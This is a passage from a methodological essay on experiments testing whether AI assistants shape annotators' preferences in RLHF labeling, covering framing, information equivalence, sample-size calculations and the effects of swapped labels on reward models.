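Incentives may add to the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often wrong, and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants sought the advice less and overrode it more often. Researchers can't reward accuracy in the same way on a question with no agreed answer. However, *Bias in the Loop* found no meaningful effect from a bonus, but the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the top tenth of annotators. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier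 work in which over-reliance fell when checking became more worthwhile.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research suggesting that people may be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. For example, someone who accepts an AI's arithmetic may resent its opinions about parenting. But the paper also cites evidence that inconsistent AI advice can influence moral judgments. AI's influence on factual tasks is therefore not a reliable minimum or maximum for its influence on subjective ones.

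A more basic problem is that factual tasks leave out preference construction. An annotator might reject every false claim in a critique and still decide how much tone matters to them based on its use of the word "lectures". Good results on facts would show that the annotator resists false information, but would give little evidence about whether the assistant can construct a preference.

### Grading items from factual to contested

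Researchers could test the inference directly by using the same assistant and interface on four sets of items. The first would be factual questions with a link where annotators could look up the answers. The second would be the same questions without the link, so that only the ease of checking differs. The third would use an assigned preference, and the fourth would be contested pairs like the smartphone answers.

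Annotators would give a first answer, read a critique favoring a randomly chosen side, and answer again. The difference in second answers between annotators who read opposing critiques measures the assistant's influence without an answer key, so researchers could compare that influence across all four kinds of item. For items with a correct answer, they could also count the four outcomes.

The items also need to be equally difficult. Annotators are easier to sway on close calls, and contested pairs are often close. Suppose that 60% of unassisted annotators choose A on every kind of item, and that A is correct wherever a correct answer exists. The results might look like this:

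| Kind of item | Choose A after a critique favoring A | Choose A after a critique favoring B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, with a link to the source | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| The same fact, without the link | 72% | 47% | 25 points |
| Assigned preference | 71% | 49% | 22 points |
| Contested pair | 78% | 40% | 38 points |

In this invented example, removing the link doubles the assistant's influence, which supports the objection about checking. The assistant's influence is 13 points greater on contested pairs than on facts that annotators can't look up. Construction could explain the extra influence, but so could compliance by people who don't care much which answer wins. If the difference on contested pairs had been close to 25 points, factual questions without links would look like a reasonable way to estimate the size of the assistant's influence there, though not its cause.

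If 400 annotators read each critique, the margin of error would be about seven points for each difference and about ten points for a comparison between two differences. A small pilot would therefore be unlikely to distinguish a difference of 25 points from one of 38.

Critiques for factual questions would be hard to match with critiques for contested ones. A critique that supports the wrong answer to a factual question may have to include something false, which an alert annotator can catch, while both sides of a contested question can be defended honestly. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by allowing only true statements in every critique and varying which ones the assistant selects. But the two critiques would then contain different facts, and a fair reversal of the assistant's side requires them to contain the same ones.

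## What happens when the framing changes but the information does not?

A critique favoring A and one favoring B may lead to different labels only because they contain different facts. Researchers can rule this out by giving two groups of annotators the same facts and changing only how the assistant presents them. If the groups' labels still differ by more than chance would explain, a difference in facts can't be the reason.

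Showing groups of annotators the same information with different framing is the most direct way to separate learning from construction. A difference between the groups doesn't prove construction, because annotators may be complying with a recommendation, or one version may have helped them notice something they already cared about. If the groups agree, that shows only that this particular change in framing didn't matter much.

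### What researchers can vary

The smallest change is to reorder the points. An assistant can mention the missing medical guideline first or last. In a stricter version, everyone reads both the critique favoring A and the one favoring B, and only their order differs. Both groups then read the same words before choosing, although they may remember the second critique better.

Tone can vary too, from a neutral list of facts to open advocacy. Even a plain recommendation can be made for one option or against the other. *Speakers' choice of frame in binary choice* (van Buiten and Keren, 2009) points out that these two forms are logically but not psychologically equivalent. A message that praises A therefore needs a counterpart that praises B, rather than one that attacks A.

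Researchers can also keep the critique's wording the same and change only its stated source, for example by crediting it to an AI, a human expert or nobody. Or they can describe the assistant's reliability in different but equivalent ways, such as "wrong 20% of the time" and "right 80% of the time".

### Three messages about the smartphone answers

Here is one matched set for the two smartphone answers:

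| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Answer A advises waiting until fourteen and cites a national medical guideline. That guideline does not exist. Answer B gives considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the parent. |
| Pro-A | Answer A is better. It cites a national medical guideline that does not exist, but it is candid and advises waiting until fourteen. Answer B is evasive: it gives considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the parent. |
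| Pro-B | Answer B is better. It is respectful: it gives considerations on both sides and leaves the decision to the parent. Answer A lectures: it advises waiting until fourteen and cites a national medical guideline that does not exist. |

All three versions make the same five factual claims, which concern A's advice, A's citation, the missing guideline, B's two-sided content and B's refusal to decide. The pro-A and pro-B versions differ in verdict, evaluative words and order. If they lead to different labels, researchers would need further versions that change one of these at a time to find out which mattered.

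Suppose that researchers randomly assign 2,000 annotators to four equal groups, and that the neutral facts come from the researchers, with no mention of an assistant:

| What annotators read | Choose A |
|---|---|
| Only the two answers | 60% |
| The answers and the neutral facts | 45% |
| The answers and the assistant's pro-A message | 55% |
| The answers and the assistant's pro-B message | 35% |

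The neutral facts lower the share choosing A by 15 points. Most of that drop probably comes from annotators learning something new, because they could not have known from the answers alone that the guideline was invented. Some of it may reflect preferences they already had, since the other facts were visible in the answers and the list may only have drawn attention to them.

The two advocating messages contain the same facts, but they produce labels 20 points apart, with a margin of error of about six points. A researcher who compared only the pro-B group with the unassisted group would have found a 25-point effect, but could not have known that about 15 points came from the facts and 10 from the way the assistant presented them.

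### When do two messages carry the same information?

The 20-point gap rules out learning only if both messages leave annotators with the same beliefs. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, gave a formal definition of this condition. They were concerned with surveys that describe an imaginary situation, change one detail and ask people what they think. In notation adapted from theirs, *K* stands for a person's beliefs about everything the researcher wants to hold fixed. The two versions are information equivalent if

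$$K_i(1) = K_i(0) \quad \text{for every person } i$$

where 1 and 0 are the two versions that person *i* might read. In the smartphone example, 1 is the pro-A message, 0 is the pro-B message, and *K* covers beliefs about the two answers and about the assistant.

Random assignment doesn't guarantee that two framings convey the same information, because people fill in details that the text leaves out. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to know how democracy affects support for attacking a country, so they showed 3,080 Americans a scenario in which a country was developing nuclear weapons. They told some people that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. People who read that it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more likely to have a Christian majority and more likely to be an American ally. The two groups differed significantly on all ten background beliefs that the researchers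 measured.

Such differences don't always lead to the wrong conclusion. In this experiment, people were still less willing to attack a democracy in the versions that reduced them. But without those versions, nobody could have known whether people were responding to democracy itself or to the wealth and alliances they imagined.

Annotators can fill in details the same way. Someone who reads that answer A is "candid" may infer that its medical advice is sound and that the invented guideline was a minor slip. Neither claim is in the message, but either would be a reason to choose A.

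### What a choice of words gives away

Annotators can also draw conclusions from the assistant's choice of wording. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) defines two descriptions as information equivalent only if readers can't infer anything relevant to their decision from which one the speaker picked. Logical equivalence doesn't guarantee this. *Half full* and *half empty* describe the same glass, but *Focus, Polarity and Framing Effects* (2009) cites Sher and McKenzie's finding that listeners can infer from the speaker's description how much the glass held earlier.

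The same argument applies to effects that psychologists have long treated as irrational. People give more money to a research team when they read its success rate than when they read the equivalent failure rate. *Framing Effects*, a reference entry by Sher and McKenzie, argues that this happens because speakers are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that impresses them. A reader who sees a success rate therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

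The argument has a simple mathematical form, which Sher and McKenzie set out in *Framing Effects and Rationality*. Let *C* be something that matters to the choice, such as answer A being disrespectful. If the assistant is more likely to write "lectures" when *C* is true, then

$$P(C \mid \text{"lectures"}) > P(C \mid \text{"candid"})$$

Suppose an annotator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that A is disrespectful. They expect the assistant to write "lectures" 80% of the time if A is disrespectful and 30% of the time if it isn't, and to write "candid" otherwise. They should raise their estimate to 73% after reading "lectures" and lower it to 22% after reading "candid". Two sensible annotators who read the same five facts but different words could therefore choose different answers without either having constructed a preference.

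This is a serious objection to matched messages, because an advocating assistant conveys an opinion by design. The objection is weaker if annotators read the answers closely enough to judge the tone for themselves, since the assistant's opinion then adds little. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence for leakage is strong for descriptions of a single proportion, such as beef that is "75% lean" or "25% fat", but they leave open how much leakage matters when people choose between gambles described as gains or losses.

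In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who are good at spotting hints in a sentence's syntax are more affected by them. Participants read a report on school tests with sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", or the same sentences with the groups reversed. Both versions assert equality, but each implies that the group named second sets the standard. Participants then said which group they thought was naturally more skilled.

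In the first experiment, with 597 people, 71% of participants cited one of these sentences when asked what had influenced them. Among the other 29%, 77% chose boys when the report named boys second, and 35% did when it named girls second. The gap was smaller among those who cited a sentence (51% and 29%). On a separate test of how well people pick up implied meaning, those whose choice matched the hint averaged 80%, and the rest averaged 70%.

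Sher and McKenzie's argument predicts this pattern, but the difference in scores is modest, and researchers can't randomly assign people to be good at inferring what others imply. People who cited the sentences were less affected only when the wording invoked a stereotype, which suggests that they noticed an unwelcome hint and rejected it. Annotators may likewise discount the word "lectures" if they think the assistant is trying to steer them.

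### Separating the facts from the assistant's opinion

The most basic remedy is to ask annotators whether they believe the guideline exists, how sound they think A's advice is and how often they think the assistant is right, then compare the answers of the pro-A and pro-B groups. Dafoe and colleagues call these comparisons placebo tests, because changing only the presentation should not affect the answers. The most useful questions are about beliefs that the messages could plausibly change and that would affect the choice.

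As with tests for carryover, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the groups hold the same beliefs. If 70% of the pro-A group and 66% of the pro-B group think A's advice is medically sound, with 500 people in each group, the true difference could be as large as ten points. Annotators who have just chosen B may also rate A's advice as less sound to match their choice, so a difference in belief could be a result of a constructed preference rather than an alternative explanation for it. Asking about beliefs first avoids this but makes people think about accuracy before they choose. Researchers can randomize which question comes first and see whether the results change.

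Another remedy is to tell annotators that a fair coin decided which answer the assistant would support. If they believe this, "lectures" would be equally likely in the earlier calculation whether or not A was disrespectful, so their estimate would stay at 50%.

Dafoe and colleagues tested the same idea by building an accident into their scenario. A gunman shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president survives and the democracy does too, while in the other the president dies and the military takes over. Because luck decided the outcome, readers had little reason to infer that the surviving democracy was richer or more Christian. This design reduced the differences in background beliefs more than the alternatives did. Asking people to think about the situation in the abstract didn't help, and adding details mostly reduced differences in beliefs about those details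 and closely related ones.

However, people have to be convinced that the outcome was due to chance. In another of their experiments, people imagined working for a firm that gave out free childcare places by lottery. Winners and losers still formed somewhat different views of the firm. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that this may be because participants weren't told the odds, so losers could assume that the firm offered only a few places and winners that it offered many. Annotators should therefore know that the odds were even and that the assistant would have argued just as hard for the other answer. The coin should also decide between messages written in advance. If the assistant chose its words after the toss, annotators could still take the word "lecture" as evidence that the answer was pushy.

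Suppose that this disclosure reduces the gap between the pro-A and pro-B groups from 20 points to 9. Some annotators had probably been treating the recommendation as evidence, but others may have read the message less carefully once they knew the assistant's side was randomly assigned. Even with 500 people in each group, the 11-point reduction would have a margin of error of about nine points. The remaining nine-point gap would be better evidence of construction than the original 20, because the recommendation no longer reflects an opinion that annotators could learn from, though they could still copy it to save effort.

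The disclosure might also give away the purpose of the experiment, leading annotators to try to produce the result they think the researchers want. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson replicated five experimental designs with over 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers were trying to show did not change the results. But telling annotators that an assistant's advice is arbitrary is different from telling them a hypothesis, because it should change how they use the advice.

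Researchers can also give a control group the same facts without an assistant, as in the second row of the smartphone results. Comparing this group with the assisted groups shows what the assistant adds to the facts. However, annotators may trust a list of facts from a researcher more than one from an AI. Whoever wrote the list also decided what to leave out, and the comparison can't detect the effect of omissions that all the groups share, just as comparing reversed critiques can't detect an influence common to both.

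### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute tested a change in how they described an AI's reliability in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the same cell-sorting task as in their earlier work. In the first of three experiments, 175 university students worked with an AI that again misjudged every 40/60 sample. Beforehand, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 received no figure. The AI was actually wrong 16.7% of the time, so both figures were rounded. Everyone judged 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it. These are the error rates on the 40/60 samples:

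| What students read | With the AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing the AI's errors protected people more than emphasizing its accuracy. The averages fit that conclusion, but the evidence that the wording had an effect is weak. The two framings differed by seven points during assistance and six points afterward, with margins of error of about 12 and 9 points. Both differences are a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the two framings directly.

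The only significant difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, in the second half of the assisted phase. Students given no figure lacked a fact that the others had, so this result is better evidence of learning than of framing. After the AI was gone, no two groups differed significantly. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they applied the AI's bias to the evenly split samples (45%, 46% and 54%, in the table's order).

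At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The average estimate was 27% in the "20% wrong" group, 35% in the "80% correct" group and 22% in the group given no figure. If the two framings had been information equivalent, the first two averages should have been about the same. They differed by about eight points, with a margin of error of about seven.

Strangely, the students who thought the AI was wrong most often did not resist it best. Estimates in the "80% correct" group also varied much more, and a few students who mistakenly typed the accuracy rate instead of the error rate could explain both the spread and the high average. The group given no figure made the most errors even though its estimate was the most accurate, so overestimating the AI's accuracy can't easily explain why those students followed it.

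In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, half of the versions of the instructions used dark cells as the sign of disease and half used light cells. This choice should not have mattered, but it determined whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or missed cases, and students made significantly more errors when the AI's mistakes were false alarms. Vicente and Matute suspected that people thought a missed disease was worse. Their next two experiments found no significant effect of the type of error, so the difference may have been due to chance.

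According to Vicente and Matute, Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song had already compared the same three kinds of description. Their participants ranked items for surviving in a desert with an AI's help. Those given a figure, whether framed positively or negatively, trusted the AI less and accepted its recommendations less often than those given none, but Kim and Song found no difference between the two framings. The two studies conflict less than Vicente and Matute's conclusion suggests, because in both the clearest effect came from giving people a figure at all. An older study by Lacson and colleagues did find that the wording affected how people used an automated aid when the task was to spot a target letter among others.

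Vicente and Matute's other experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second experiment, people with the AI's help misjudged about 17% of the critical samples if they saw the warning and about 30% if they didn't. In the third, the warning made little difference while people had the AI's help (32% compared with 35%). After the help ended, the error rates were 15% with the warning, 24% without it and 6% in a group that never had help. The warning may be useful, but it adds information, so it doesn't test framing.

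Praise for an assistant can also carry information. *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (University at Buffalo School of Management, 2025) reports that people were more forgiving of an AI's small mistakes, but not its major ones, when they had read that it was competent. A claim of competence gives people a reason to expect good advice, so their trust could have changed because they learned something about the AI.

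### Changing the name on the same words

Some experiments change who people think wrote the text they are judging. The stated source needs to be randomly assigned, because people who can tell where a text came from may differ in other ways. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), annotators who could identify human writing preferred it, while others tended to favor machine text. Knowing the source may have changed their preference, but they may also have had different taste to begin with. The study had only two or three annotators for some languages, too few to separate these explanations.

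Swapping the labels on two texts tests whether framing alone changes which one raters prefer. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), raters compared a human text with an AI's version of it. In the rephrasing task, they chose the AI version 51.2% of the time when the texts had no labels, and 68.4% of the time when the AI version was labeled "Human Generated" and the human text was labeled as AI. The texts were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the rise.

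But a label also gives raters information, in this case false information. It could be relevant to raters who value human authorship or expect people to write better than machines. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) had people choose which of two passages better matched a given literary style, a question for which authorship should have mattered less. They chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. A reader who was unsure about the style might still have used the label as a clue to quality.

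The same study tested 13 AI models, which chose the AI passage only 29.8% of the time when it was correctly labeled as AI-generated. In assisted labeling, an assistant that can see who wrote each answer might therefore pass its own reaction to the label on to the annotator.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, used the same approach with images. They showed 30 people 240 faces, half real and half AI-generated. Both kinds of face could appear with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. The researchers recorded participants' eye movements and electrical brain activity.

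Real and AI-generated faces produced almost identical brain responses. Labels seemed to matter more, especially false ones, which produced a slightly larger signal of a kind researchers associate with reconsidering an image. But the estimated difference was 0.17 microvolts, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.36, so it could have been zero. This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests.

The experiment also compared falsely labeled faces with unlabeled ones, so the extra text on the screen could have caused some of the difference. Participants judged whether AI had made each image, not whether they liked it, so the experiment doesn't show that labels change preferences. Its design is more useful for labeling than its results, because pairing each real origin with each stated origin lets researchers separate the effect of what an item is from the effect of what people believe about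 it.

### Moral and political judgments

In assisted labeling, the more relevant framing is who people think is giving the advice, and the evidence on its effect is mixed. Glickman and Sharot's participants absorbed less of an AI's bias when they thought its answers came from a person, while Schroeder and colleagues found that telling people that suggested tags came from AI made little difference.

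*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests with political content. GPT-4o wrote a message in favor of each of four policies, such as paying college athletes and importing drugs. Each of 1,601 Americans rated one policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated the policy again. The message came with a note crediting an expert AI, a note crediting a human policy expert, or no note. Most people believed the notes (95% for the AI note and 89% for the human one).

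Support rose by 9.7 points on average, and the stated source made no significant difference. The version labeled as AI was one point less persuasive than the version labeled as human, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. Among older participants, however, the AI label reduced the effect by about three points. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which people were unlikely to hold firm views, where you would expect constructed preferences to be most common. Even these views did not depend much on the stated source.

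However, both notes claimed expertise, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a source they considered unqualified. It also doesn't show why support rose. People could have learned from the evidence and expert endorsements in the messages, and the advocacy could have influenced them in other ways. Every participant read a persuasive message, so some of the rise could even have come from answering the same question twice. A group that read the same evidence in a neutral tone would have helped separate these explanations.

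An experiment without AI shows that political judgments can differ even when everyone has the same figures. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed people small declines in unemployment and inflation and asked whether each had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either the Democratic president, Obama, or a Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 ("worse") to 100 ("better"), people's ratings were 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the party they opposed.

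Different knowledge of the numbers can't explain this gap, but different standards for the word "better" could, even without a difference in preference. A small decline in unemployment could reasonably count as "better" or "about the same", and people may be stricter about calling it "better" when the other party would get the credit. Labels such as "slightly better" are ambiguous in the same way, so changing the framing could change how annotators use the scale without changing which answer they prefer.

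For moral judgments, the closest thing to a pair of matched messages may be the advice without an argument in the trolley experiment. It had a large effect, although it told participants only what ChatGPT recommended and gave no facts about the dilemma. Telling participants that a coin had picked the recommendation would show how much of the effect depended on their taking it as a considered opinion.

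## Which combination of designs would settle the question?

None of these designs separates all four explanations by itself, but each explanation predicts a different set of results across the designs:

| Explanation | Reverse the assistant's side | Remove the assistant | Score labels on known answers | Change the frame, keep the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Little change, because either critique helps people find the answer they already prefer | The new label lasts | More labels match an assigned preference, and a wrong recommendation does little harm | No change |
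| Learning | Labels change only if the critiques contain different facts | The new label lasts as long as the belief does | Accuracy rises after true facts and falls after false ones | No change, unless people treat the assistant's opinion as evidence |
| Compliance | Labels follow the assistant | The effect disappears, unless people repeat their earlier answers | Labels follow the assistant whether it is right or wrong | Labels follow the recommendation |
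| Construction | Labels follow the assistant | The effect may last or fade | Little effect, because taste doesn't decide the right answer | Labels follow wording and emphasis, even without an explicit recommendation |

### The most telling pattern

Suppose every pair contains a firm answer and one that leaves the decision to the user, as in the smartphone example. Four randomly assigned groups label such pairs, and three weeks later they label new ones without help. In this invented example, these percentages of labels favor the firm answer:

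| What annotators read in the first session | First session | Three weeks later, new pairs, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answers | 54% | 54% |
| The answers and neutral facts | 50% | 53% |
| The same facts, from an assistant arguing for firm answers | 60% | 56% |
| The same facts, from an assistant arguing for open ones | 40% | 51% |

The last two groups read the same facts, but the direction their assistant argued was assigned at random. Their labels differed by 20 points while the assistant was arguing, which compliance alone could explain. Three weeks later, with no assistant to comply with and no earlier choices on these pairs to repeat, their labels still differed by five points.

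Revelation can't easily explain those five points, because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of original preferences. If the assistants had only helped people express those preferences, the two groups should have given similar labels. Construction therefore best explains the lasting gap. The other 15 points could be compliance, or preferences that annotators constructed and then lost.

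Researchers would also have to design the experiment to rule out other explanations. For example, annotators may have learned from the assistant by taking its opinion as evidence that firm advice works better. Telling them that the assistant's side was chosen by coin flip, as described earlier, makes this less likely.

Annotators might also conclude that the developer wants firm answers and keep giving them after the assistant is gone. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) describes a remedy for a similar problem, where participants give the answers they think the researchers want. The researchers present the follow-up as an unrelated study, with a generic invitation, a new consent form and some questions on other topics. Annotators who think they are working for someone else have less reason to keep giving the answers they think the first developer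 wants.

Uneven attention is harder to rule out. One assistant may have taught people to notice evasiveness and the other to notice pushiness, even though everyone already cared about both and had a settled way of weighing them. To test this, researchers could end the study by showing everyone both critiques of the same pair and asking them to choose again. If the gap closed, uneven attention would be a plausible explanation. If people still chose differently, the case for construction would be stronger.

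Finding no lasting gap would be less informative, because it could mean either that the assistant constructed no preferences or that the ones it constructed faded within days or applied only to the original pairs.

### Mixtures that remain hard to separate

Compliance and short-lived construction produce almost the same data. An annotator who sincerely preferred B for ten minutes gives the same labels as one who clicked B to get through the task. Collecting unassisted labels immediately after the help would narrow the possibilities, since compliance should stop when the help does, while a constructed preference might take longer to fade. But a habit of choosing firm answers could also last for a few more pairs.

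Learning and revelation overlap when an assistant points out something the annotator could have seen. Researchers can partly separate them by comparing messages that mention only visible features with messages that add an outside fact, such as the missing guideline. If messages about visible features change labels, new information about the answers can't be the reason. But an annotator who notices a pushy tone for the first time may be recognizing an old dislike or forming a new one.

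People might comply at first and then come to prefer an answer because they remember choosing it. The experiment below would also count that as construction. Adding a group that reads the critiques without recording labels would separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the critique.

An average gap of five points also wouldn't show how many people had changed. With 20 labels per person, the margin of error on one annotator's rate of choosing the firm answer is about 22 points, so researchers couldn't reliably identify who had changed.

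### One experiment, step by step

The following experiment combines the designs:

1. **Prepare the items.** Researchers collect several hundred contested pairs, each with one firm and one open answer of similar length. Chance decides which pairs each annotator sees at each stage. Twelve more pairs have known answers. Six ask which answer is more accurate, and six ask for a choice on behalf of an imaginary user with stated priorities. The firm answer is correct in half of each six.
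2. **Collect baseline labels.** Everyone labels ten contested pairs alone, says how strong each preference is, and answers questions about how well firm and open advice work.
3. **Assign the groups.** Chance puts each person in one of the four groups in the table above. People in the two groups with an assistant learn that a coin chose its side and that it would have argued just as hard for the other one.
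4. **Provide the help.** Everyone labels 20 contested pairs and then the 12 with known answers, reading whatever their group receives. For half of the contested pairs, the messages include an outside fact. Everyone then labels ten new contested pairs without help.
5. **Check beliefs.** Annotators say which facts they believe, how sound the advice in each answer is, what they think the developer wants and, if they had an assistant, how reliable it was.
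6. **Wait three weeks.**
7. **Retest without help.** In what looks like a separate study, annotators label 20 new contested pairs, then ten old ones. The old pairs come last because they might reveal the connection. Annotators then answer the belief questions again.
8. **Show both sides.** Annotators read the two opposing critiques of each old pair, in random order, and choose once more. The researchers then explain the whole experiment, including why they hid the link between its two parts.

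Asking annotators to label pairs before they see the assistant could change how they respond to it, as in the foreign-aid experiment that Ho and Min discuss. But Haaland and colleagues cite research by the people who ran that experiment as finding little evidence of such bias overall. Using different pairs at baseline from those used later is a reasonable compromise, because annotators then have no earlier answer to defend.

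Haaland and colleagues report that experiments that give people information usually follow up after one to eight weeks, so a three-week gap is within the normal range. A longer wait tests persistence better but loses more participants. Researchers also need to repeat the belief questions, because what people learn can fade as quickly as a constructed preference. In one experiment that Haaland and colleagues review, people initially moved 32% of the way toward an expert forecast of a recession, but two weeks later they were only 13% of the way there.

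The belief questions should use words or a different scale if a message contains numbers. Otherwise, people may repeat a number they have just read without believing it.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Researchers should preregister the analysis, which means publishing it before they collect any data. The main comparison is between the two groups with an assistant, on the 20 new pairs three weeks later. It uses the percentage of labels that favor the firm answer. Five other comparisons help to explain the result:

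- The same two groups while they have the assistant, which gives the total effect of its side.
- The same two groups on the old pairs at the retest, which may also show memory or a wish to be consistent.
- The facts-only group against the group that saw only the answers, separately for pairs with and without an outside fact.
- Each assisted group against the facts-only group on known answers, when the assistant is right and when it is wrong.
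- The beliefs of the two assisted groups, with confidence intervals, to see whether different beliefs could account for different labels.

The researchers also shouldn't remove annotators for being inconsistent after assigning the groups. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, so removing inconsistent annotators could change the average opinion as well as reduce noise. If an assistant made annotators more or less consistent, removing the inconsistent ones would also exclude different kinds of people from different groups. The researchers can avoid this by screening annotators with attention checks before assigning them.

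Dropouts raise a similar problem. The researchers should invite back everyone they assigned to a group, including people who ignored the assistant or left the first session early, and analyze them in their original groups. They should also report each group's return rate.

If 72% of one assisted group and 68% of the other return, the extra returners could be people with unusually strong preferences. One check is to equalize the return rates by removing the 5.6% of the larger group with the strongest preferences, then repeat the analysis removing the 5.6% with the weakest instead. With a standard deviation of about 19 points between people, each version would change the estimated gap by about two points, so even this small difference in return rates matters for a five-point result.

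### How many annotators does it need?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference between 50% and 55% firm labels. They use the conventional 5% two-sided test and want an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. If every label were independent, each group would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45)}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560 \text{ labels}$$

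But 20 labels from one person tell researchers less than one label from each of 20 people, because some people nearly always prefer firm advice. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike one person's labels are compared with labels from different people. With *m* labels per person, the required number of labels grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$$

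Each group therefore needs about 4,500 labels, or 226 people. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 152 |
| 0.10 | 2.9 | 226 |
| 0.20 | 4.8 | 374 |

The standard deviation of 20 points in earlier examples corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12, which would require roughly 250 people per group. A pilot study should measure the correlation on the actual items. Asking each person for more labels helps only a little. With 40 labels per person and a correlation of 0.1, each group would still need 191 people.

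Annotators who share a vendor or working conditions may also give similar labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators. In its illustration, a correlation of 0.1 within clusters of 200 workers reduces 1,000 annotators to the equivalent of about 48 independent ones. Researchers can avoid most of this loss by dividing each vendor's annotators among all four groups, so that shared conditions affect every group equally.

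If 30% of people drop out, each group has to start with about 323 people, or roughly 1,300 in total. The whole experiment would collect around 100,000 labels. They would cost about $50,000 at 50 cents per label, the rate in Ghafouri and colleagues' earlier cost example.

Even this sample may be too small. Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 people per group, or 1,000 if 30% are expected to drop out, partly because information usually changes preferences much less than beliefs. In one experiment they describe, people became 9.7 points more pessimistic about the chances of escaping poverty, but their policy preferences hardly changed. With 20 labels per person and a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same person, a study with 700 people per group could detect a difference of about 2.9 points.

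Comparing two differences takes even more data. Testing whether telling annotators about the coin changes the gap between the two assisted groups, for example, requires four groups instead of two. To detect a five-point change in the gap, each group must also be twice as large, so the study needs four times as many people as the two-group comparison, or 16 times as many to detect a 2.5-point change. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* adds that the required sample depends on the shape of the pattern as well as its size.

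A difference between two gaps can also be an artifact of measuring preferences in percentages. Suppose an assistant raises the share of firm labels from 50% to 55% on close pairs. An equally strong influence in log-odds would raise it only from 90% to 91.7% on easy pairs, so the assistant would seem to have three times as much effect on the close pairs. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* describes this problem and warns against interpreting such a difference when it is smaller than both main effects.

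### How much damage do changed labels do?

Five points is a convenient target for a calculation, but researchers also need to know whether an effect that size would noticeably affect a model trained on the data. Wu's experiments help answer this. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on 160,800 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. Wu then tested both models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

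The reward margin is the average difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping 16.3% of labels halved it in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the chosen answer higher, was much less sensitive. These are the smaller model's results:

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs that the model ranked differently after the swaps |
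|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

At 10%, most of the changed rankings canceled out, because the model began ranking some pairs wrongly and others correctly. A developer who monitored only accuracy would probably not notice the changes. Some of them may also be ordinary variation between training runs.

Wu also tested whether worse reward models choose worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest from samples of increasing size. Wu scored these picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. Choosing from all 64 answers raised that score by 0.335 when the selecting model was also trained on the original labels, but by essentially nothing when half of its training labels had been swapped. The scores that the swapped-label model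 gave its own picks kept rising, so its picks would have appeared to keep improving.

Which labels change matters as much as how many. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two other ways, choosing the pairs with either the largest or the smallest reward margins. Swapping the close pairs changed 40% of the smaller model's rankings and nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clear ones changed 23% and left the signal largely intact. Annotators are easier to sway on close calls, so the labels an assistant changes would probably do more damage than the same number of random swaps. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise models the chance of a reversed label as depending on features of the pair, including answer length and reward margin.

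These percentages aren't safe limits for a developer. Wu's models were small by current standards, and Wu did not use them to train a language model. The swaps also added to mistakes already in the dataset, which Wu estimates at 10 to 15% of labels.

### Why random swaps are a poor stand-in for a steady push

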